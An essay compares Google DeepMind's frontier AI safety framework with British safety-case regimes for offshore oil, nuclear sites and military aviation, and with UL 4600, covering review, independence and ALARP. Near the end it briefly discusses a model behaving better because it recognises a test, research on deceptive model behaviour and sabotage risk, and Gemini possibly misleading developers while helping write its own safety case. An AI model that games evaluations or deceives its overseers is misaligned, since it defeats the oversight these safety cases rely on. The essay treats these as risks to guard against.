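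The regulator also sees the design of a new production platform before the operator writes the safety case, and has three months to raise concerns. Moving the living quarters away from the gas equipment is much cheaper at the design stage than after the platform is built. A comparable step for AI would be an outside review of the plans for a training run.

An independent "verifier" examines the equipment that prevents major accidents, including computer programs. Under the regulations, verifiers can't examine anything they are or have been responsible for, and they must be far enough from the management of that work to stay objective. The operator has to consider the verifier's reservations before declaring the equipment suitable.

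#### After the regulator accepts the case

An operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results. It must also revise the case whenever appropriate. A revision that makes a material change has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

The regulator can order a revision and explain why it is necessary. If the operator's answer isn't good enough, the regulator can suspend the whole safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. Google's framework has no equivalent of suspension.

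The operator also has to follow the procedures described in its case. If a company promised to test its gas detectors every month and now wants to test them every three months, it must first revise the case and, if the change is material, wait for acceptance. Testing less often without doing so could lead to a criminal prosecution. Google DeepMind's framework has no explicit rule that staff must keep to the safeguards described in an approved safety case, although a reviewer would presumably expect them to.

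If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must bring the risk back down, stopping the activity if necessary. It then has 24 hours to tell the regulator what it has done.

### Nuclear sites

A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site in Britain, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to it. ONR's 2026 guide to safety cases describes three of these conditions, which require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, proper arrangements for producing safety cases, and proper arrangements for reviewing them. Most of the licence conditions set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on safety documentation. In that respect the nuclear rules are about as flexible as Google's.

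The company checks its own case before ONR does. Specialists who didn't write the case assess it, and a nuclear safety committee advises on the most important matters. At least one committee member must be independent of the company's operations. The committee can't veto a decision, but the licence requires the company to have the committee and consult it, so managers can't choose a friendlier group for a doubtful case.

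ONR then gives permission in stages. A company may write one safety case before construction, another before it brings in radioactive material and another before routine operation. ONR can set hold points between them, where work stops until inspectors are confident enough to let it continue. In its guide, ONR expects the company to explain, before a risk exists, how it will control the hazard. Google DeepMind's review comes later, just before deployment.

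Inspectors examine a sample of the safety case, chosen in proportion to the risk, as ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells them to. A regulator's agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that every page is right.

Licensees must also carry out a periodic safety review, normally every ten years. They compare the plant with modern standards, inspect ageing equipment, and look at accidents elsewhere and changes in their own staff and organisation. They must then judge whether the plant is fit to run for another ten years. A reactor can fail this review even if nobody has altered it, because steel ages and engineers learn about new dangers. If a major shortfall emerges during the review, ONR expects the licensee to act immediately.

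### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. His inquiry published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

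The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger from the pipe. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The review, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

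One reason was that the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that they thought it "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, so the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. That record didn't establish that the aircraft was safe, because even if a certain kind of disaster happened once every ten years on average, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The aircraft were also getting older, which made their past record a worse guide to their future safety.

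The independent checking failed too. BAE Systems finished its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified, and the inquiry criticised QinetiQ for not properly doing its job as adviser. A second organisation's approval of a safety case means little if it doesn't read the evidence or isn't prepared to object.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had little part in the work. According to ONR's guide, staff at the Nimrod's base didn't know the original safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Someone who saw fuel leaks every week might have asked about the hot pipe.

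Haddon-Cave (2013), in a speech to the oil industry titled *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the deeper causes of these failures "organizational and managerial". After his review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator and made named senior officers personally responsible for the risks to life from the aircraft they operate. Google DeepMind's framework does not name a person or post to hold this kind of responsibility.

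### Self-driving vehicles and UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020 as the standard for autonomous products, is closer to Google's situation because it was written for software. A self-driving car relies on machine learning, its developer keeps updating it, and nobody can list every situation it will meet.

UL 4600 doesn't set a limit for acceptable risk, so the developer has to propose one and defend it. It lists many topics and common mistakes that the safety case should address, and a developer who leaves one out has to explain why. Google DeepMind also lists factors for its reviewers, but only as things an assessment "could" consider. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, and it ties claims to measurements from real use, as the section on revision describes. Following the standard is voluntary.

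Makers of self-driving cars can eventually collect the accident data that AI developers lack. Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. A large enough fleet can cover that distance, but no responsible AI company would wait for enough attempted biological attacks to measure its models' risk in the same way.

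### ALARP and the limits of tolerable risk

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

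ONR reduces this to two questions that the company must answer: what more could it do, and why shouldn't it? ONR does not consider whether the company can afford a measure.

The word "grossly" makes a large difference. For example, a safeguard that costs £200,000 and lasts 20 years might cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten members of the public from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over its lifetime, it would prevent 0.018 deaths on average. At £2 million per prevented death, the benefit is £36,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard.

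The law sets no fixed figure for gross disproportion. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, a former head of HSE suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. With a factor of ten, the company in the example would have to spend up to £360,000, so it would have to install the safeguard. ONR adds that this arithmetic can support an ALARP argument but can't replace one.

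#### The published numbers

Britain also has limits on how much risk a person should face, whatever the cost of reducing it. HSE developed them for nuclear power and later extended the approach to other industries in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The consultancy Risktec gives the usual values for one person's yearly risk of death:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
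| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit for workers roughly matched the risk in dangerous jobs such as mining and deep-sea fishing, and Risktec considers it quite lenient for an oil platform. The limit for the public is ten times stricter.

These limits are separate from ALARP. A risk of 1 in 50,000 to the public is tolerable, but a company that could halve it cheaply would break the law if it didn't. A risk may also be unacceptable even though the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. ONR would then normally expect the plant to stop operating, unless there is no safer alternative.

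Limits on individual risk work badly for a product that affects people worldwide. If an AI model gave each of eight billion people a 1 in a million chance of dying each year, each person's risk would be broadly acceptable, yet about 8,000 people would die each year on average. Britain's limits for accidents with many victims are more relevant. HSE has suggested that the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be less than 1 in 5,000. For accidents killing 100 or more, ONR treats a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable and wants new nuclear sites to aim for 1 in 10 million.

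Such a limit would still not settle how to divide the allowed risk between developers. If ten developers each met the 1 in 5,000 limit, their combined risk would be about 1 in 500.

#### How Google's test differs from ALARP

Google DeepMind's test requires only that the increase in the likelihood of harm be acceptable. Under ALARP, the company would also have to consider each further safeguard it could add and explain why it left any out.

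The two approaches also treat other companies differently. Google can cite a rival's model with weak safeguards as a reason its own release adds little risk. A nuclear company has to reduce the risks from its own site even if the plant next door is more dangerous. It can refer to good practice elsewhere, but ONR accepts a practice only if it meets the legal standard. Google, by contrast, may settle for the security that other developers apply to similar models.

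Google DeepMind writes of "balancing safety with innovation", whereas ONR says it has no authority to weigh national interests, such as maintaining the electricity supply, when it makes a decision. The benefits of electricity to society do matter when the government or a regulator decides which risks are tolerable at all, but the operator of an individual power station can't use them to justify leaving out a safeguard.

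British nuclear policy may move closer to Google's position. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and said that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. It also recommended a new test of proportionality. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had lobbied for almost the same wording, argues that the question should be what is proportionate rather than what is grossly disproportionate. The government said in March 2026 that it would carry out the recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change*.

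Even then the resemblance would be partial, because a nuclear company would still have to persuade ONR that a safeguard it left out was disproportionate, while Google can decide that itself.

### The procedures side by side

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Offshore oil (UK) | Nuclear sites (UK) | Military aviation (UK, since Nimrod) | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case | Google staff | The operator, or the owner of a drilling rig | The licensed company, often with contractors | The Ministry of Defence, with contractors | The developer |
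| Who reviews it | An unnamed internal "governance function" | The regulator; an independent verifier checks critical equipment | Internal assessors, an advisory committee and ONR | Independent advisers and the officers responsible for the risk | An independent assessor |
| Who can refuse | The same internal function | The regulator | ONR | The officers responsible for the risk | Nobody outside the company, unless a law or contract adds someone |
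| Standard for acceptance | An "acceptable" increase in the likelihood of harm | Major hazards identified and risks controlled as the law requires, including ALARP | ALARP, with numerical targets as a guide | Tolerable and ALARP | Limits that the developer proposes and defends |
| Legal force | Company policy, with some backing from state law | Operating without an accepted case is an offence | Condition of the site licence | Binding rules within defence | Voluntary standard |
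| Duty to revise | "May be updated"; material updates go to the governance function | When appropriate or when the regulator orders it; full review at least every five years | Continuous upkeep; full review normally every ten years | Kept current while the aircraft is in service | When the product or the evidence changes |
| Publication | Test results and safeguards, but no promise to publish the case | No general duty; a copy stays on the installation | No general duty; ONR publishes many of its own assessments | Not normally public | Not required |

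California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer decides most of what goes into the framework. If Google relies on version 3.1 of its framework to comply, California could penalise it for skipping a review it had promised, but probably not for accepting too much risk.

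Google does better than the older industries in publishing hundreds of pages of test results on its website, which an oil company doesn't normally do. But the public can rely on a regulator to read an oil company's safety case, and nobody outside Google has a right to read Google's.

### Which differences justify a weaker procedure?

Industries developed safety cases for machines that change slowly and fail by accident. Frontier AI models differ in several ways, and Google could reasonably argue that they need different rules. Some of these differences justify leaving out part of the industrial procedure, but others are better arguments for making it stricter.

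#### Deliberate attackers

Valves fail by accident, so engineers can test 1,000 of them and estimate how often the next one will stick. AI safeguards face attackers who look for the weakest one and tell each other when they find it, so a model's high refusal rate in testing may not last.

Nuclear companies also face saboteurs, but mostly deal with them in separate security plans. ONR's guide covers only nuclear safety, and in it ONR asks for clear links between the safety case and those plans. A misuse safety case for an AI model has to focus on the attacker, so the industrial examples are less helpful there.

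This is a good reason not to demand a single failure rate from Google. Claims about robustness should still be specific, because a company can report how skilled its testers were, what they knew about the safeguards and how far they got.

#### Rapid change

An offshore operator gives six months' notice and reviews its safety case every five years. A fixed six-month wait would make little sense for Google's Flash models, because the company may replace them sooner than that.

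Google could use shorter notice periods and reuse parts of earlier safety cases. The nuclear regulator ONR already allows similar reuse when a company builds several reactors to one design. The company can use the previous reactor as a template without reopening every argument, provided that the overall risk is low and the company accounts for new lessons and differences between sites.

But rapid change is a reason to review a case more often, and Google has no fixed interval. ONR also accepts continuous review programmes, in which a company examines each topic on its own schedule over the ten years. An AI developer could do the same on a shorter schedule, for example by checking new jailbreaks every week and the assumptions about attackers every three months.

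Suspending a model is also easier than closing a nuclear plant. Radioactive waste remains dangerous after the reactor stops, and an oil well still needs management after production ends. Google can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, provided nobody has stolen or published the weights. The interruption would hurt customers, but a suspension rule would be more practical for AI models than in the industries that already have one.

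#### Missing accident data

Engineers estimate the risk of a severe nuclear accident from smaller failures, because nobody can confirm by observation that a site has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing 100 people. They know roughly how often pumps stop and power supplies fail, and they can use physics to work out what happens to the reactor if both occur together. Nuclear companies also lack statistics on the worst accidents, but they have good data on the parts and a theory of how their failures combine.

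AI developers have neither for a language model. Google can't calculate the probability of sabotage from component failure rates, because the model has no components in that sense. Google has some data on individual safeguards, such as filters and account checks, but not on how often they will fail together in a real attack.

Google is therefore right that a precise number would often be misleading. It could instead follow ONR's approach to new technology, which demands more rigour where there is no established good practice. The company should start with the safest option, document the alternatives it considered and explain why it didn't choose a safer one. That would work for AI without any accident statistics. For instance, a safety case for Gemini could begin with a release only to vetted users and explain what made a wider release reasonable.

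#### No expert regulator

When Cullen recommended a safety case for every oil platform, HSE already had inspectors who understood fires, pressure and steel. Governments have fewer people who understand frontier models, and the companies may hold the best evidence. A regulator without enough expertise could approve bad safety cases or delay good ones.

That may explain why Google decides for itself, but not why the framework lacks a rule on independence. The offshore regulations allow a company's own employee to audit its safety management if they are independent enough of the system to be objective. Google could adopt the same definition now. Under it, the person who led the work on refusals couldn't review the evidence that refusals work, but someone in another part of Google could.

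Google shouldn't publish a working jailbreak, just as a nuclear company shouldn't publish its guards' patrol times. But Google could still publish what the safety case claimed, when the reviewers accepted it and which conditions they attached.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Britain hasn't had another offshore fire or explosion as deadly as Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory in the early 1990s. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters had happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a 27% chance of none in 33 years, even if safety cases made no difference. Platforms also got better equipment and a new regulator around the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped.

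Other methods have good records too. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a certification programme that relies on detailed requirements and documented proof that staff have met them. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme.

Few studies compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Researchers have had more success finding flaws in the cases themselves. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found logical fallacies in real safety arguments while compiling *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. They found that the methods could give implausible answers, and that their inventors had usually supported them with an illustrative example instead of an experiment.

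#### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks it is a mistake to ask people to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people given this task will look for evidence that the system is safe and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. They would look in different places if they were trying to show that it is unsafe. She would have engineers search for ways the system could cause harm, starting early in the design.

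A red team might report 200 failed attacks on a model and two that partly worked. A team writing a safety case has a reason to treat those two as grading errors, while a team trying to prove the model dangerous would spend the next week on them and might turn them into a reliable jailbreak.

The Nimrod safety case fits her description well, since it began from the belief that the aircraft was safe. But that doesn't show that the outcome would have been better without a safety case. Engineers who believed the aircraft was safe might have analysed its hazards carelessly anyway.

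#### Paperwork

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases that were too long, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors tended to check whether staff had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. He recommended an article by Kelly, who had listed seven traps for people who write safety cases. The worst, in Kelly's view, is treating the document as the goal. Another is the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a known problem because redesigning the product would cost too much.

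Britain's nuclear industry still has these problems after decades of using safety cases. The 2025 review called for safety cases to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that it had merged two of its guides into one in response. ONR wants companies to use their safety cases to run their plants, rather than write them mainly to satisfy the regulator. The chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, said this would need a "mindset shift" by regulators and industry, S&P Global reported.

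An internal procedure like Google's avoids some of this because staff aren't writing for a regulator, but launch deadlines may have a similar effect.

#### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this criticism and have changed the method in response. Haddon-Cave himself wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start from what might go wrong.

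A more formal answer is to write down the possible objections, which engineers call defeaters, and deal with them one by one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a version called eliminative argumentation. Confidence in a claim grows as the authors rule out reasons to doubt it. For a claim that attackers can't get past a model's safeguards, the doubts might include:

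- The testers were less skilled than real attackers.
- The graders missed harmful answers written in code or another language.
- The model behaved better because it recognised the test.
- Staff changed the safeguards after the test.

If the company can rule out every doubt except the third, reviewers know which one they are accepting when they approve the model. But the people who rule out the doubts may also write the list, and they can't rule out a doubt they never thought of.

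That is why most replies to Leveson also call for independent assessors. Kelly observes that writing a safety case and criticising one take different skills, and that the skill of criticising is often missing. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so formal independence isn't enough. Assessors also need some protection if they reject a safety case. A company could also pay a team to argue against release, then give its report to the reviewers along with the safety case.

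#### Applying the lessons to frontier AI

Several groups have tried these ideas on AI models. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked through an argument that a model couldn't give dangerous help with cyber attacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but found that trying could improve the argument. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

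*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 paper that uses the British defence definition, is more critical. It argues that AI alignment researchers have adopted the idea of a safety case without enough of the methods safety engineers developed for it. Its case study covers deceptive behaviour by a model and help with CBRN weapons.

Anthropic has tested adversarial review on a real model. In October 2025 it published a pilot report arguing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, along with a critique by an internal team whose job is to challenge such claims. METR also reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but objected to parts of the reasoning. Readers could see the argument and the objections together, which they couldn't do when Google DeepMind published its scheming safety case. Anthropic's report came out months after the model, so it wasn't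 a condition of release.

In its guide, ONR now asks nuclear companies to disclose where they have used AI to draft a safety case or analyse the evidence, and to check the results properly. The same rule would be useful at Google, where staff could ask Gemini to help write the argument that Gemini is safe. If Gemini had a hidden tendency to mislead its developers, it could do so while helping with that argument.
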